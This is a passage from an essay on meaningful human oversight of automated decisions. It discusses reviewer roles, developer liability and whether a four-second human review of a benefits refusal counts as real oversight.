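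The formula also works poorly when a person can't do the check. Htin argues that if a hospital buys a tool because it detects patterns in scans that doctors can't see, asking a doctor to verify those patterns imposes an almost infinite burden. The doctor might still be able to order another test, but if no independent evidence exists, her approval adds no assurance and the hospital has to rely on the developer's testing.

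Htin would presume a developer negligent after an unexplained harm unless it could show that it had followed a recognised standard for managing risk. This would help injured people who can't find out how the system works. However, a developer could follow every documented step and still sell an interface that reviewers can't use. To rely on this defence, a developer should also have to provide results from tests with people doing the actual job.

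The agency can also protect its reviewer by stating exactly what her role is. Htin uses a classification of human roles by Crootof, Kaminski and Price. In a "friction" role, the person deliberately slows the decision. For example, a judge writes down her reasoning before she sees a risk score, then has to reconcile the two if they differ. In a "resilience" role, the person takes over cases the system was not built to handle, so the system has to show her when it is uncertain. If the agency gave its reviewer only the resilience role, it could not fairly blame her for an ordinary error in a file the system never passed to her.

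### A defence that does not depend on accuracy

Most of these arguments treat the reviewer as a device for catching errors. Some people want a human decision-maker for another reason:

1. Someone who faces a life-changing decision should be able to explain her circumstances to whoever makes it.
2. Whoever makes it should be able to answer for the decision and reverse it.
3. Software cannot answer for a decision in this sense.
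4. Therefore, a person should hold the power to decide, even if this does not make decisions more accurate.

Green reports a philosophical argument that justice to individuals requires human judgement when a decision involves ethics or context. Green also reports research in which people found it dehumanising to be assessed by an algorithm. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the drafters of Article 14 may have made a similar choice, accepting some human error so that people keep the power to decide.

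Green wrote in 2022 that algorithms follow predetermined rules and cannot adapt to new circumstances. That is less convincing now that a chatbot can respond to an explanation nobody anticipated. The point about answerability is harder to dismiss, because although a chatbot can give reasons for a refusal, an applicant can't call it to account before a tribunal or hold it to a promise to put things right.

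The main difficulty is that the extra errors harm applicants. If the agency's system is wrong on 50 of 1,000 daily applications and reviewers working alone are wrong on 100, then having reviewers decide means that 50 more people get a wrong decision each day. Someone who wrongly loses her rent money may not feel treated with more dignity because a person made the mistake. The defence of human decision-making is more convincing if people can hear appeals and reverse decisions without having to make every decision unaided.

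### When the review lasts seconds

A reviewer who approves a refusal in four seconds hasn't had time to read the applicant's reasons. She can sign the refusal, but if the applicant calls, the reviewer can only read out what the system wrote. She can still reverse the decision, but she has learned nothing that could lead her to do so. This review therefore can't be defended on the ground that the reviewer is answerable for the decision. Her signature may even mislead the applicant into thinking that someone has considered the applicant's explanation.

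A four-second review may be enough if the reviewer spoke to the applicant the day before and is now checking that the letter contains the agreed figure. Meaningful oversight depends on whether someone with the power to change the decision has considered the applicant's case before the decision takes effect.

The agency could do this better if its ten reviewers concentrated on the 300 refusals that the system recommends. They would have 12 minutes for each, which would often be enough time to phone the applicant and ask about the missing invoice. The agency would still need a lawful basis for automating the grants, but everyone facing a refusal could speak to a person with the power to change it.

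A call before the refusal puts the burden on the agency. An appeal afterward is a weaker substitute because, as Green points out, the person already harmed has to ask for help.

It would also give an inspector something definite to check. She could phone a sample of refused applicants and ask whether anyone called them, though she couldn't tell whether the reviewer had listened with an open mind. She could also divide the reviewers' hours by the number of refusals to find the average time available for each. If the average is four seconds, whoever set the workload should have to explain it.
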